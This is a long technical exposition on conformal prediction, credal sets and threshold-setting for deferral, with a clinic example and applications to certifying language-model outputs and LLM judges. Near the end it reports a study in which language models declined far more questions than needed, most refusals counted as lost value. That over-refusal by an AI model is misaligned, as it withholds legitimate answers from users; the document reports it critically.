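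Caprio, Dutta and colleagues reply that such averaging hides epistemic uncertainty, because the final distribution does not show how far its components disagreed. However, a Bayesian can measure that disagreement before averaging, for example with mutual information. The stronger reply is that the new prior is as hard to justify as the old one. A clinic that expects half of such marks to be harmless would act, while one that expects a third would defer, and the ten images cannot establish which expectation is right.

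But the clinic still has to do something with the image, and Γ-maximin bases that choice only on the worst case. If the model acts on ten images, its expected loss could be up to 0.067 higher than the loss from deferring, or up to 0.10 lower. Γ-maximin uses only the first figure, while a Bayesian average takes both possibilities into account. A worst-case rule makes more sense when the possible harm is much larger than the possible benefit, as when a hospital might send a patient with sepsis home.

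## How the three kinds of region are related

For the clinic's image, the 90% conformal set was {harmless mole, melanoma}. With a hundred similar images, the 90% Bayesian region and the 90% imprecise highest density region contained the same two labels. The match with the Bayesian region depends on these particular numbers, but every non-empty conformal set is an imprecise highest density region for a credal set built from its own p-values.

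Cella and Martin showed in 2021 and 2022 how to build this credal set. Caprio, Sale and Hüllermeier proved that the two regions are equal for full conformal prediction, and Chau and colleagues extended the proof to the split version, which the clinic uses.

### From p-values to a credal set

The construction has three steps:

1. Raise the largest p-value to 1 and leave the others alone. Cella and Martin's name for the condition that some label has a p-value of 1 is consonance.
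2. Let the upper probability of any set of labels be the largest p-value in it. The lower probability of a set is then 1 minus the upper probability of the labels outside it.
3. Keep every distribution that gives no set of labels more than its upper probability.

The clinic's p-values of 0.35, 0.12 and 0.04 become 1, 0.12 and 0.04, which gives these bounds:

| Labels | Lower probability | Upper probability |
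|---|---|---|
| harmless mole | 0.88 | 1 |
| melanoma | 0 | 0.12 |
| other | 0 | 0.04 |
| harmless mole or melanoma | 0.96 | 1 |
| harmless mole or other | 0.88 | 1 |
| melanoma or other | 0 | 0.12 |

At α = 0.10, the region needs a lower probability of at least 0.90. "Harmless mole" alone has 0.88, and adding melanoma brings the total to 0.96, so the region contains both labels. At α = 0.15, "harmless mole" alone is enough. Both regions match the conformal sets.

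The first step of the general proof is to show that, for each upper bound, some distribution in the credal set reaches it. If a set A doesn't contain the top label, one such distribution gives the label in A with the largest p-value a probability equal to A's upper probability, and gives the rest to the top label. This distribution satisfies every bound because any set containing the top label has an upper probability of 1, and any other set containing the chosen label has an upper probability at least as large as A's. If A contains the top label, a distribution that gives that label probability 1 reaches A's upper bound, which is also 1.

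A set has a lower probability of at least 1 − α exactly when the labels outside it have an upper probability of at most α. This holds exactly when no label outside the set has a p-value above α, or equivalently, when the set contains every label whose p-value is above α. Those labels make up the conformal set, so it is the smallest set with a lower probability of at least 1 − α, and every other such set contains it.

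Caprio, Sale and Hüllermeier credit a short argument of this kind to Martin and also give a longer proof. They note that a 2001 theorem about fuzzy sets already implies the equality. Their definition requires a lower probability of exactly 1 − α, but no set of the clinic's labels has a lower probability of exactly 0.90, so here it must be at least 1 − α.

### Raising the largest p-value

Without the first step, all three labels together would have an upper probability of 0.35, which no distribution could satisfy because its probabilities must add up to 1. Dividing every p-value by the largest would also fix this, giving 1, 0.34 and 0.11, but the set at α = 0.10 would then contain all three labels. Raising only the largest p-value is therefore more efficient.

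Raising the threshold just enough to include the top label changes the prediction set only when the original set is empty. The new set contains that label, so coverage cannot fall. The drawback for deferral is that an ambiguous image with an empty LAC set now gets a single label, and the model accepts it instead of deferring it to a human. A clinic that uses LAC should therefore check for empty sets before raising the threshold.

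In return, the clinic gets a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − α, the true label does not fall in any set of labels whose upper probability is α or less. This guarantee covers all such sets at once, so the clinic can choose a set, such as "melanoma or other", after seeing the p-values. It holds because if the true label falls in such a set, its p-value is at most α, and this happens with probability at most α.

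Chau and colleagues call this guarantee strictly stronger than coverage. It is stronger than coverage at one chosen α, but the proof needs only coverage at each α, which the original p-values already satisfy. The benefit of raising the largest p-value is that the clinic can then treat the p-values as upper probabilities.

### Average coverage and the true distribution

Like coverage, the guarantee holds only on average, so the credal set may not contain the true distribution for this image. Every distribution in the clinic's set gives at most a 0.12 chance that the mark is not a harmless mole. If the classifier's raw output is right, that chance is 0.30, so the true distribution lies outside the set.

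This matters if the clinic uses the set to make decisions. *An imprecise-probabilistic characterization of frequentist statistical inference* (2021) suggests applying the decision theory of imprecise probability to sets of this general kind. With a loss of 1 for every error, Γ-maximin accepts the top label if the second-largest p-value is at most d. If there are no empty sets, this is the same as the single-label rule with α = d. At d = 0.20, the model would report the mole as harmless because the second-largest p-value, 0.12, is below 0.20, even though the expected loss under the raw probabilities is 0.30.

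Caprio, Sale and Hüllermeier conclude that the implied credal set contains the true distribution, though they note that the work they rely on does not show this explicitly. The conclusion fails even when there are no inputs. Suppose the outcomes are independent draws from one population, and a fixed score ranks them without ties. The set then contains the true distribution only if long-run coverage is at least 1 − α for every α at once. With n calibration cases, the chance of this is 1/(n + 1), which is 1% when n = 99.

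To see why, give each calibration case a number, the share of the population with a higher score. These numbers are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The condition requires the jth smallest number to be at most j/(n + 1) for every j. Cut the interval from 0 to 1 into n + 1 equal spaces and join its ends to form a ring. Place the cases one at a time, each in the space that contains its number or, if that space is taken, in the next free one around the ring. One space stays empty, and by symmetry it is equally likely to be any of them. The condition holds exactly when the empty space is the last one in the original interval.

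### Measures based on p-values

Set size ranks cases only roughly. Caprio (2025) points out in *Towards cardinal uncertainty quantification in AI* that a region twice as large does not mean twice the uncertainty. With three labels, a non-empty set can also have only three sizes, so a clinic that wants to defer the most doubtful 20% of its images will often find many images tied.

The implied credal set allows finer measures, such as Caprio's example, the generalised Hartley measure. It is easy to compute here because the evidence supports only nested sets: {harmless mole} with weight 0.88, {harmless mole, melanoma} with 0.08, and all three labels with 0.04. These weights are the gaps between successive p-values, and the measure is 0.08 × log₂ 2 + 0.04 × log₂ 3, or 0.14 bits. The entropy difference works less well because the credal set always includes the distribution that gives the top label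 probability 1. The set's lowest entropy is therefore zero for every image, and the measure would count all uncertainty as epistemic.

Chau and colleagues propose two other measures. The first is the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any set of labels. For a set A, this gap equals the upper probability of A plus the upper probability of its complement, minus 1. Either A or its complement contains the top label and so has an upper probability of 1. The gap therefore equals the largest p-value in the set without the top label. It is greatest when that set includes the label with the second-largest p-value, so the measure equals that p-value, which is 0.12 for the clinic's image.

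The second measure uses all the p-values. Write them in descending order as π₁ to π_K, with π₁ = 1 and an extra π_{K+1} = 0. The measure is

Σ (π_{k−1} − π_k) π_k, with k running from 2 to K + 1.

It is the average, over α from 0 to 1, of the largest p-value among the labels that the conformal set leaves out. For the clinic's image, the set leaves out no labels when α is below 0.04. For α from 0.04 to 0.12, the largest excluded p-value is 0.04, which contributes 0.08 × 0.04 = 0.0032. From 0.12 to 1, it is 0.12, which contributes 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.1056. The total is 0.1088.

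Both measures have weaknesses as deferral scores. The weighted sum is zero for p-values of 1, 0 and 0, as it should be, but it is also zero for 1, 1 and 0, when the data cannot separate a harmless mole from a melanoma. With two labels it equals π₂(1 − π₂), where π₂ is the second p-value, so it falls once π₂ passes one half. The second-largest p-value avoids this problem, but its ranking depends on the conformal score. LAC ranks images by their second-highest probability, so an image with probabilities of 0.55, 0.45 and 0 looks more doubtful than one with 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. APS correctly ranks the second image as more doubtful. With u = 0.5, the second label scores 0.775 for the first image and 0.505 for the second, and a lower score means a higher p-value.

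Chau and colleagues call the two measures epistemic because both describe disagreement among the distributions in the implied set. But neither measure necessarily shrinks as more data are collected. If the clinic collected 9,999 calibration images with the same spread of scores, the p-values would stay close to 0.35, 0.12 and 0.04. A high value of either measure is therefore not enough reason to collect more data.

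For numerical outcomes, the measures usually take nearly the same value for every case. Suppose a model predicts the thickness of a lesion, and the score is the distance from the prediction. The p-value is 1 at the predicted thickness and falls with distance in the same way for every patient, so the second-largest p-value is effectively 1 and the weighted sum is about one half for everyone. Dividing the distance by an estimate of each patient's variability changes how quickly the p-value falls, but every p-value still occurs, so the measures stay the same. Chau and colleagues show that the weighted sum is also constant under CQR, provided the intervals are not empty. Interval widths can still differ between patients, but those differences come from the underlying model, not the conformal step.

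### Posterior predictive density as a conformal score

A Bayesian model can supply the conformal score, for instance the negative of its posterior predictive density. The conformal region then contains every outcome whose density is above some cut-off, just as a Bayesian highest-density region does, but the cut-off is set using calibration cases instead of the model's probabilities. *A Category-Theoretic Analysis of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the conformal region a "validity wrapper" around the Bayesian region, because the conformal region guarantees coverage at every sample size.

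Caprio reports a theorem that the two regions converge as the data grow, meaning that the largest distance from a point in one region to the nearest point in the other approaches zero. The theorem requires that the outcomes lie in a bounded, closed range or a similar space, that some outcome have a p-value of 1, and that the predictive density vary continuously with the data and the prior.

The conformal region also matches the ordinary 90% Bayesian region only if the model is correct. Suppose a model fixes the standard deviation of the noise at 0.4 when it is really 0.8. Its 90% interval extends 0.66 on either side of the mean and covers only 59% of outcomes, however much data it has. The conformal interval has to extend 1.32 on either side to cover 90%.

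Even when the model is correct, conformal and Bayesian regions can differ for individual images. In the earlier example, LAC gave the hard images two labels, but their 90% Bayesian regions contain all three, because the Bayesian cut-off differs from image to image. APS comes closer to the Bayesian regions in this example.

*The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025) argues that guaranteed long-run coverage is worth having. It calls it a form of misrepresentation to interpret intervals probabilistically when they lack this coverage. It also notes that clinical trials regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration must control error rates even when their design is Bayesian.

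Wu, Lohmanova and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via Decision-Theoretic Threshold Selection*, combine a Bayesian score with the explicit aim of keeping regions small. They minimize the region's expected size, subject to its long-run miss rate being at most α with probability at least 1 − β over calibration sets. Size grows with the threshold, so they choose the smallest threshold that meets this condition. To check the condition, they give random weights to the calibration cases and to one imaginary case that counts as a miss. With m misses among n calibration cases, the total weight on misses follows a Beta(m + 1, n − m) distribution. The same calculation led the clinic to take the 94th smallest score instead of the 90th.

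One test used data from 442 diabetes patients, an 80% coverage target and a prior that wrongly put the noise close to zero. Bayesian intervals covered 49.2% of outcomes. The new method covered 80.0%, and ordinary split conformal prediction covered 78.8% with slightly narrower intervals. In a simulation where outcomes clustered around two separate values, the new method's regions had an average total length of 2.07, against 4.82 for split conformal intervals, which had to include the gap between the clusters. An earlier method that also used density-based regions reached 2.06, so the gain came from the density-based score, not the new method's optimization.

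In a test on breast cancer data, Bayesian regions covered 98.9% of diagnoses against a target of 80%, which Wu and colleagues count as a failure. But these regions contained 1.05 labels on average, while the new method's contained 0.83, so at least 17% of the new method's regions must have been empty. A clinic would probably prefer the Bayesian regions, since a single label that is nearly always right is more useful than an empty region.

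### A bridge between the approaches?

Caprio says that conformal prediction "bridges (and perhaps subsumes)" the Bayesian, frequentist and imprecise approaches. The equality of regions supports the claim that it bridges them. A clinic can build both a conformal set and a credal set from the same p-values, and a Bayesian model can provide the score used to compute those p-values.

The second verb is too strong, because conformal p-values lead only to credal sets in which some label has an upper probability of 1. With ten images, the imprecise Dirichlet model gives no label an upper probability above 0.75, so no set of p-values can produce its credal set. Nor can p-values produce a single Bayesian distribution that spreads its probability over several labels. Two methods can also return the same region with different guarantees, because 0.90 may be an average over images, a statement about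 clinics drawn from a prior, or a bound that holds under every distribution in a set.

Conformal prediction needs no prior, so Caprio, Sale and Hüllermeier compare it to an imprecise analysis that allows every possible prior. Such an analysis learns nothing from a finite amount of data, because some priors are so extreme that the data barely changes the result. Conformal prediction does learn, and they conjecture that this is because it gives up part of Walley's coherence, a set of consistency conditions on betting prices. How to reconcile the two approaches remains an open problem.

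### Credal sets with a coverage guarantee

Some methods guarantee that the credal set contains the true distribution. They need calibration images labelled with distributions, such as the share of a large group of dermatologists who chose each diagnosis. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier, 2024) treats the whole distribution as the outcome to predict. One of its scores is the total variation distance between the predicted and actual distributions. With this score, the credal set contains every distribution whose distance from the prediction is within the conformal threshold.

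Suppose the clinic's threshold is 0.15. The probability that the mole is harmless then ranges from 0.55 to 0.85, so the chance of error could be as high as 0.45, and Γ-maximin defers at d = 0.35. If the calibration and new images are exchangeable, sets built this way contain the true distribution for at least 1 − α of images on average. With this score, the set has the same radius for easy and hard images, but a model that predicts a distribution over distributions can give wider sets when it is less certain.

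A panel of dermatologists gives only a noisy estimate of the true distribution, and the guarantee applies to that estimate. To extend the guarantee to the true distribution, the method assumes that noise changes the score by less than ε with probability at least 1 − δ. It then calibrates at the stricter level (α − δ)/(1 − δ) and adds ε to the threshold. With α = 0.10 and δ = 0.02, that level is 0.082. A clinic would struggle to justify a value for ε without knowing the true distributions.

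Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, score a distribution by averaging the model's scores for the labels, weighted by the distribution's probabilities. This gives a convex set of distributions without requiring consonance. The set contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − α, and an imprecise highest density region built from this set at level 1 − δ contains the true label with probability at least (1 − δ)(1 − α). If α and δ are both 0.05, the region contains the true label with probability at least 90.25%.

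The paper also proposes using the lowest entropy in the set to measure aleatoric uncertainty. But a weighted average cannot exceed its largest component, so every non-empty set of this form includes the distribution that gives the label with the best score a probability of one. The lowest entropy is therefore always zero, as it was under consonance.

### Bernoulli prediction sets

Javanmardi and colleagues construct Bernoulli prediction sets, which include each label with a set probability. Their method can start from any of these credal sets. With ten similar images and the imprecise Dirichlet model, the 90% region contained all three labels. A Bernoulli prediction set always includes "harmless mole" and includes each of the other two labels with probability 0.76. Its coverage is still at least 0.90 under every distribution in the credal set, and its expected size is 2.52 labels instead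 of 3.

The randomness is awkward for deferral because both other labels drop out in about 6% of draws, and the single-label rule would then accept an image that it otherwise defers.

The guarantee depends on what the clinic knows about its credal sets:

| Assumption about the credal sets | Calibration for the prediction sets | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| They contain the true distribution for every image | none | coverage of at least 1 − α for every image |
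| They contain it for at least 1 − ε of images | none | coverage of at least 1 − α for at least 1 − ε of images |
| None | exchangeable images with known label distributions | coverage of at least 1 − α for a new image, with probability at least 1 − β |

Conformalised credal sets satisfy the second assumption on average, but the resulting prediction sets can be large. On CIFAR-10, with a 90% coverage target and ε = 0.1, the prediction sets averaged 6.55 of the ten labels and met the target for 97% of images. With ε = 0.3, they averaged 1.18 labels and met the target for 84% of images.

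In the third case, the method raises the coverage required under the credal set until enough calibration images reach 1 − α under their known distributions. Javanmardi and colleagues tested this on credal sets from ensembles of networks, with both 1 − α and 1 − β set to 0.90. Before calibration, 52% of CIFAR-10 images and 33% of medical scans in a two-label task had at least 90% coverage. Calibration raised these shares to 90% and 94%. When they used single labels instead of distributions, the shares were 52% and 77%. With full distributions, the calibrated sets for the scans contained an average of 1.93 of the two labels, so a model that acted only on single-label sets would pass nearly every scan to a human.

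## Setting a threshold that meets an error target

A model with 90% coverage can be less than 90% accurate on the cases it accepts, because coverage also counts deferred cases and most of the misses can fall on single-label sets. Suppose a clinic runs the method at α = 0.10 on 1,000 images and accepts the 500 that get a single label. The method permits about 100 misses. If all of them are among the accepted images, the model is wrong on 20% of the cases that nobody checks.

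An accepted case is wrong exactly when its single-label set misses, and an empty set always misses. The total probability of a miss is at most α, so

error rate among single-label sets ≤ (α − P(empty)) / P(single) ≤ α / P(single).

With two possible labels, a set containing both always includes the true one, so the first inequality becomes an equality if coverage is exactly 1 − α. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) proves this equality. It also finds that earlier papers used several different formulas without adjusting them for split conformal prediction, where one fixed calibration set can give long-run coverage above or below the target.

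The formula gives an estimate without new labels. If 1,000 new images at α = 0.10 produce 20 empty sets and 500 single-label sets, the estimate is (100 − 20)/500, or 16%. With three possible labels, this is an upper estimate. Its accuracy also depends on the calibration set. If the clinic's 99 calibration images happen to give a long-run miss rate of 13%, the figure becomes (130 − 20)/500, or 22%.

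Lowering α reduces misses but usually also single-label sets, so the ratio of the two may fall slowly. In one test by Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues, no value of α gave more than about 40% of cases a single label.

### Scanning thresholds from strict to lax

A more direct method counts the model's errors on the labelled cases that it would accept. The clinic chooses an error target r and a tolerated probability of failure δ, then takes these steps:

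1. List the candidate thresholds from strictest to laxest before looking at the labels.
2. At the strictest threshold, count the accepted calibration cases, m, and the share of them that the model gets wrong, ê.
3. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate that is too low with probability at most δ.
4. If the bound is at most r, move to the next threshold and repeat. At the first failure, stop and use the last threshold that passed. If none passed, defer every case.

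A simple choice for the third step is the Hoeffding bound, ê + √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)). With 12 errors in 400 accepted cases and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.03 + 0.061 = 0.091, which meets a 10% target. The number of errors follows a binomial distribution, so an exact bound is also available. It is the error rate at which 12 or fewer errors in 400 cases would have probability δ, about 0.044 here.

Suppose the clinic has 1,000 labelled images, and its classifier is wrong on 240 of them. With r = 0.10 and δ = 0.1, the scan might look like this (the counts are invented):

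| Accepted | Errors | Error rate | Hoeffding bound | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 0.010 | 0.097 | 0.026 |
| 300 | 6 | 0.020 | 0.091 | 0.035 |
| 400 | 12 | 0.030 | 0.091 | 0.044 |
| 500 | 25 | 0.050 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| 600 | 45 | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0.091 |
| 700 | 70 | 0.100 | 0.146 | 0.116 |

With the Hoeffding bound, the scan stops at 500 accepted images, so the clinic uses the threshold that accepts 400. With the exact bound, the clinic can accept 600 under the same guarantee.

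The guarantee holds because the scan stops at the first failure. A threshold is bad if its true error rate is above r. Since the scan moves in one direction, it can choose a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the list passes its test. That happens with probability at most δ, however many thresholds the list contains. Kotte (2026) gives this proof in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* and notes that it doesn't require the error rate to rise steadily as the threshold loosens.

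Testing every threshold and keeping the most lenient one that passes would be less safe. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* shows that if N bad thresholds are tested independently, at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − δ)^N. For 20 thresholds and δ = 0.1, this is 88%. Tests on the same calibration cases are not independent, so the real probability is usually lower, but it can still be well above δ. A standard correction is to run each test at δ/N, which loosens every bound.

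The scan can fail at its strict end because few cases remain there. For a 10% target with δ = 0.1, a threshold cannot pass under the exact bound with fewer than 22 accepted cases, even if the model gets all of them right. The Hoeffding bound requires at least 150. A scan that starts with a threshold accepting only 20 cases therefore fails immediately, even if a laxer threshold would have passed easily.

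### Guarantees on average and with high probability

The scan gives a high-probability guarantee, meaning that at least 90% of calibration sets lead to a threshold whose true error rate is at most r. A guarantee in expectation, such as conformal coverage, limits only the average over calibration sets, so an individual clinic can still miss the target.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) introduced a high-probability method called selection with guaranteed risk. It uses the exact binomial bound but finds the threshold by binary search, which needs about log₂ n tests for n labelled cases. Each test gets an equal share of δ, so 1,000 cases need ten tests at δ/10 each. On CIFAR-10, with δ = 0.001 and about 5,000 labelled images, the model accepted 79% of test images at a 1% error target and was wrong on 0.92% of those it accepted. At a 5% target,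 it accepted 96% and was wrong on 4.9%.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) generalised the approach. It tests the hypothesis that a threshold's error rate is too high, and accepts the threshold only if the data reject that hypothesis. The scan is one way to organise these tests. The method can also control several error rates at once by requiring a threshold to pass a test for each. For example, the clinic might want at most 10% errors among accepted images and at most 1% missed melanomas. The second condition requires at least 230 accepted calibration images, even if none of them is a missed melanoma.

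The same method can control selection-conditional coverage, which is how often prediction regions contain the truth among accepted cases. This is useful when a model gives sets or intervals instead of single labels for the cases it accepts. Angelopoulos and colleagues use one threshold to reject unfamiliar images and another to set the size of the prediction sets for the rest. On CIFAR-10, they required the system to reject at most 5% of ordinary images and to give sets containing the true label for 99% of the images it accepted. Both conditions held at the chosen confidence level, and the system also rejected over 99% of images from a different collection.

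Conformal risk control, by contrast, gives a guarantee in expectation. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, assume a loss between 0 and some maximum that never rises when the threshold becomes stricter. With a maximum loss of 1, the method chooses the laxest threshold for which

(total loss on the n calibration cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 stands for the worst possible loss on the new case. If the clinic knew the new case's loss, it could choose the laxest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. By exchangeability, the expected loss on the new case would then be at most α. The threshold actually chosen is at least as strict, so its loss is no higher. If the loss is 1 when a prediction set omits the true label and 0 otherwise, the method reduces to split conformal prediction. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk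 control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives a construction that improves on any valid method of this kind under exchangeability, but it still controls only the expected loss.

For deferral, the loss can be 1 if the model accepts a case and gets it wrong, and 0 otherwise. In the clinic's example with α = 0.05, the threshold that accepts 600 images passes because (45 + 1)/1,001 is below 0.05, while the next threshold fails. On average, at most 5% of all patients therefore receive a wrong label from the model. The clinic may care more about this figure than about the error rate among accepted cases, which can still be as high as 0.05 divided by the acceptance rate.

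The error rate among accepted cases does not meet the method's condition because deferring more cases can raise it. If the model accepts ten cases and gets one wrong, deferring one of the correct cases raises the error rate from 10% to 11%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) handles this by assigning a loss of 0 to a correct accepted case, 1 to a wrong one and r to a deferral. The expected loss is at most r exactly when the error rate among accepted cases is at most r. When a stricter threshold defers a case, the loss on that case falls from 1 to r if the model was wrong and rises from 0 to r if it was correct.

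The original method can fail badly with such a loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest replacing each loss with its highest value at any stricter threshold, which makes it monotone. Here, that would give every correct case a loss of r, so no threshold could pass and the model would defer everything. Angelopoulos instead chooses the laxest threshold whose average loss on the calibration cases is at most r, and adds a correction for how much that threshold depends on any one case. Let K be the most places the threshold can move in the ranking when one case is removed. The expected loss exceeds r by at most 2·max(r, 1 − r)·E[K]/(n + 1). With r = 0.10, n = 999 calibration cases and an average K of 5, the excess is at most 0.009.

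The paper adds the same amount to the error rate among accepted cases, but algebraically that amount must first be divided by the acceptance rate. If the model accepts half the cases, the correction is 0.018. K is usually small when the score ranks cases well, and the clinic can estimate K's average by resampling the calibration data.

| Method | What it limits | Type of guarantee | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
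| Split conformal prediction | misses over all cases | in expectation | exchangeable |
| Conformal risk control | a monotone loss over all cases | in expectation | exchangeable |
| Its non-monotonic extension | errors among accepted cases, with a correction | in expectation | exchangeable |
| Selection with guaranteed risk | errors among accepted cases | with high probability | independent draws |
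| Learn-then-test | errors or misses among accepted cases, or several rates at once | with high probability | independent draws |

### The floor on deferral

Some targets are out of reach unless the model defers many cases. Let μ be the model's error rate when it accepts everything, and let a be its acceptance rate under some deferral rule. Errors among accepted cases make up at most r·a of all cases if the rule meets its target. Errors among deferred cases cannot exceed 1 − a, the share of cases deferred. Therefore

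μ ≤ r·a + (1 − a), which gives 1 − a ≥ (μ − r)/(1 − r).

With μ = 0.24 and r = 0.10, the model must defer at least 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%, of cases. These are Kotte's figures for a 72-billion-parameter language model that extracts names from news text. A 3-billion-parameter model from the same family has a μ of 0.42 and must defer at least 35.6%. A more accurate model can lower this minimum, but more calibration data or a tighter bound cannot.

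A rule reaches the floor only if the model would have been wrong on every deferred case. If the model would have been wrong on a share e of them, the rule must defer a share (μ − r)/(e − r) of all cases. In the clinic's table, the threshold that accepts 700 images has an error rate of exactly 10%. The other 300 images include 170 errors, so e is 0.57 and the formula gives 30%. The imperfect ranking therefore raises deferrals from 15.6% to 30%. The safety margin raises them further, to 40% with the exact bound and 60% with the Hoeffding bound.

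### Certifying the outputs of language models

Kotte tested how often a scan finds any acceptable threshold for language models. The study covered six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from families released in 2024 and 2025. The models extracted names, answered factual questions, answered exam questions and filled in structured records. Each of the 716 configurations combined a model, a dataset, a confidence score and an error target between 5% and 20%. Kotte calls the method conformal risk control, but it gives a high-probability guarantee, with δ = 0.1.

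Three bounds gave different numbers of successes:

- The Hoeffding bound certified 51 configurations (7.1%). It depends only on the average loss and the number of cases.
- The empirical Bernstein bound certified 72 (10.1%). It also uses the variance of the losses, so it is tighter when nearly all outputs are right.
- A betting method certified 80 (11.2%). It starts with a stake of 1 and bets, one output at a time, that the loss will be below the target. If the true error rate is at or above the target, no betting strategy has an expected gain, so the stake grows tenfold with probability at most 0.1. A threshold passes if the stake reaches that level.

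None of the certified configurations exceeded its target on held-out data. Over five random splits, each of the three methods had one violation, out of 261, 361 and 409 certified configurations respectively. These rates are far below the permitted 10%, so the bounds were conservative.

Most certificates came from easy tasks. The models' average error was 3% on structured records but between 33% and 80% on the other datasets, well above the targets. The betting method certified 82% of the 88 configurations with low variance in their losses, but only 1.3% of the other 628. Looser targets allowed more certificates. At a 40% error target, the best bound certified 28% of configurations for extracting names, 19% for exam questions and 13% for factual questions. The Hoeffding bound did best at these looser targets because the Bernstein bound includes an extra term that outweighs its advantage when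 losses vary a lot.

The floor, which Kotte gives as the main reason for the failures, only sets a minimum number of deferrals. A model with a 36% error rate could still meet a 10% target by deferring 60% of cases if its score ranked them well, but most scores did not. AUROC, a common measure of ranking, is the chance that a correct output scores higher than a wrong one, and random guessing gives 0.5. Two scores based on the probabilities of the generated words had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.62 on everything except structured records. The best general score, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.82, was the share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the model's main answer. Combining several scores improved the ranking slightly but allowed no additional configurations to be certified.

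The scan's design may also have contributed, because it began at the strictest threshold that accepted at least 20 outputs. With 20 outputs and no errors, the Hoeffding bound is 0.27, so the scan fails immediately at every target up to 20%. Even with no errors, the first threshold would have to accept at least 38 outputs to meet a 20% target and 150 to meet a 10% target. Some configurations might have passed if the scan had started at a looser threshold.

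### Model judges that escalate

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies the scan to language models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. The target is a minimum rate of agreement with the human majority on the cases the system judges. A cheap model judges first. If its confidence is below its threshold, the case goes to a stronger model, and if no model is confident enough, the system gives no verdict. The three judges were Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now several generations old.

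To produce a confidence score, the judge sees a few examples of one person's preferences and then judges the new pair. This is repeated with examples from up to five people, and the score is the average of the resulting probabilities. If the simulated people disagree, confidence is low. With GPT-4 on a chat dataset, the score had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for the model's ordinary probability and 0.55 for the confidence it stated in words.

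The main tests used 500 calibration cases, δ = 0.1 and 1,000 random splits of the data. The table compares the scan with two simpler rules for GPT-4 alone. One accepts a verdict if the model's confidence is at least the target. The other picks the lowest confidence threshold whose error rate on the calibration cases meets the target, with no safety margin.

| Rule | Summaries, 90% target: cases judged | Runs that met the target | Chat answers, 85% target: cases judged | Runs that met the target |
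|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence at least the target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| No safety margin | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Scan with three judges | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Without a safety margin, the threshold met the target in only about half of the runs, as expected of a method that is right on average. The scan met it in just over 90% of runs, close to the guaranteed rate, and judged about as many cases. It could judge that many partly because it used the cheaper judges and chose a threshold for each one, so the comparison doesn't isolate how much the safety margin reduces the number of cases judged.

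With a target of 80% agreement with people on chat answers, the system judged 78% of cases at about a fifth of the cost of using GPT-4 for everything. GPT-4 alone agreed with people 77.8% of the time, so it usually missed that target. The cases the system left undecided were also harder for people, who agreed with one another 82% of the time on those cases, compared with 90% on the ones it judged. Sending the undecided cases to a single person would therefore not guarantee the majority's answer.

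### Using any uncertainty measure as the score

The scan never uses the score as a probability. Geifman and El-Yaniv require only that it rank cases, so the clinic can use any of the three approaches:

- From a Bayesian model, it can take one minus the highest posterior predictive probability. A bad prior may worsen the ranking, but it cannot invalidate the error bound.
- From a credal set, it can take the best label's highest expected loss, which is the quantity that Γ-maximin compares with d. The width of the set is also a valid score but often a poor one, because a narrow set can still give the best label a high chance of error.
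- From conformal prediction, it can take the second-largest p-value. Without empty sets, this amounts to the single-label rule, with the scan choosing α to meet the error target. The clinic should calculate the p-values from one set of labelled cases and run the scan on another.

The guarantee is the same for all three, but the number of deferrals can differ greatly. With μ = 0.24 and r = 0.10, a perfect ranking would let the model accept almost 84% of cases, given enough calibration data. A random ranking would leave the error rate at 24% for every threshold, so the model would nearly always defer every case after the scan.

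This gives developers a reason to train models for better rankings. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) reward a language model for a wide gap in confidence between partial solutions that tend to lead to the right answer and those that don't. The model was almost as accurate on mathematics problems as after ordinary training (61.8% against 62.1%), and its confidence was closer to its accuracy. They report that the method also made conformal risk control more efficient.

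### Error targets and costs

Chow's rule sets the threshold from d, the penalty for a deferral, and requires no labelled cases if the model's probabilities are right. Setting the threshold to meet an error target requires labelled cases from the same population as the cases the model will be used on, but the probabilities don't have to be right and nobody has to choose d. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of a self-driving car that hands control to its driver, where d would be hard to choose.

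An uncalibrated threshold on stated confidence has neither advantage. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, had eleven language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, rate their confidence in the facts needed for each of 817 questions. The models answered only if the average rating reached a threshold. At a threshold of 0.90, they answered 87.6% of the questions and were right on 89.7% of those. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 reduced accuracy only to 88.5%, so the threshold was a poor guide to accuracy despite the close match at 0.90.

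When the models had to answer every question, they were wrong 13.1% of the time. Reducing this error rate to 10.3% requires declining at least about 3% of questions, but the models declined 12.3%. Şenol classes 69% of those refusals as lost value and 31% as correct abstentions.

Error targets have the drawback of limiting only the average error rate among accepted cases. In the clinic's table, the 600 accepted images have an error rate of 7.5%, but the last 100 include 20 errors. The next 100, which the model defers, include 25. The 10% target therefore has roughly the same effect as Chow's rule with d between 0.20 and 0.25, although nobody chose that value. A clinic that considers a deferral 0.35 times as bad as an error would want the model to accept the next 100 as well.

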